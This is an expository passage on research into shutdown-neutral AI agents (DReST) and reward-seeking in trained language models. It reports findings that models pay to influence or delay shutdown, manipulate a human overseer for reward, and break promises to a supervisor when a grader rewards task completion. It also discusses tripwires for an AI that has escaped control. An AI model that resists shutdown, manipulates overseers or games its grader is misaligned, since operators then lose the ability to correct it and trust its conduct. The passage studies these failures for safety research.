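In the main test by Thornley and colleagues, an agent had four steps to collect coins, or eight if it first pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They scored neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They scored usefulness as the share of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collected.

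After 131,072 rounds, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness, while DReST agents scored 0.995 and 0.900. The formula doesn't need an exact value for m. In another grid, where the researchers didn't divide by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin for one length was worth 1 and the coin for the other was worth anything from 0.1 to 10. But 0.5 is a weak standard, since an agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time reaches it.

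These agents stored a separate policy entry for each situation in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used PPO and a related method, A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| Method and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
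| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting. The usefulness score doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short run with fewer coins, so it leaves out part of what an owner would lose.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. When it could increase its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. A model that had learned to answer at random would also produce a figure close to 47%.

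A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a better test. The researchers trained two larger models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks with short and long runs, then tested them on 500 questions of a new kind. As in the example with scores of 10 and 20, influencing shutdown in these questions raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

| | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
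|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.789 → 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.418 → 0.227 |
| Questions where paying is the likeliest answer | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, because both models ended well below one half. Control questions support the neutral interpretation for Qwen, which favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at each length and was nearly indifferent when it left those scores unchanged. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned a general tendency to avoid influencing shutdown, which could be just as safe but isn't what the theory predicts.

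The models only answered questions about shutdown, so they had no real opportunity to resist it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents neutrality as removing one source of resistance, the attempt to gain more by running longer. Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a safeguard for agents whose other goals are wrong. That works only if neutrality is easier to instil than good goals. They think it may be, because a training program can easily measure the length of a run, but they haven't tested this.

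### Whether the reward's sign becomes the agent's goal

AIXI chooses actions by calculating future rewards, so changing the sign of those rewards changes its aims. A trained network contains no such calculation unless training produces one. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent seeks.

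In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and picking up rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button, since nothing has reinforced decisions made for its sake. Turner argues that training selects for high reward no more than it selects for everything that goes with high reward, such as getting rubbish into bins. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main goal.

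On this view, negative rewards can teach an agent to end its episodes without giving it a general desire to end. A robot that falls early to escape penalties has learned to fall in the situations it met during training, and it may ignore an unfamiliar off-switch. This is a serious problem for the tripwire, which relies on the agent using an exit that it was previously too weak to reach. If the agent never reached any exit in training, no reward reinforced ending, and if it practised with an easy button, it may have learned only to approach similar-looking buttons.

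For many language models, the sign of the reward doesn't affect training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so taking 3 from every reward leaves every advantage the same and produces the same model, even if all the rewards become negative. To change how the model treats endings, a designer would have to reward shutdown itself or penalize each step.

Turner's argument also has a gap for language models. It depends on an agent starting training without thoughts about reward, but a language model has already learned about rewards and grading from text. Turner noted in 2022 that this could change the analysis. If a model sometimes reasons about what will score well, and that reasoning helps it score well, training can strengthen the reasoning.

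Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the two preferences were reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

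Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 other coding tests, the models also sided more often with the grader's preferences on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents set users, company leaders and European law against one another, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it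 correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

These results are strong evidence against the view that trained models ignore reward. They fit Turner's account of how reward works, since training can reinforce reasoning about the grader like any other reasoning, but they weaken the prediction that such reasoning will stay secondary. Højmark and colleagues expect it to spread because working out what the grader will reward helps in many tasks.

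The experiments don't show that a model values the reward number itself. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, and the experiments don't distinguish between these motives. They also didn't test shutdown. A reward-seeking model might shut itself down if it believed that a grader would approve, but Højmark and colleagues point out that its target becomes undefined when no grader is present. A tripwire has to work on an AI that has escaped its operators' control, and there may be no grader in that situation.
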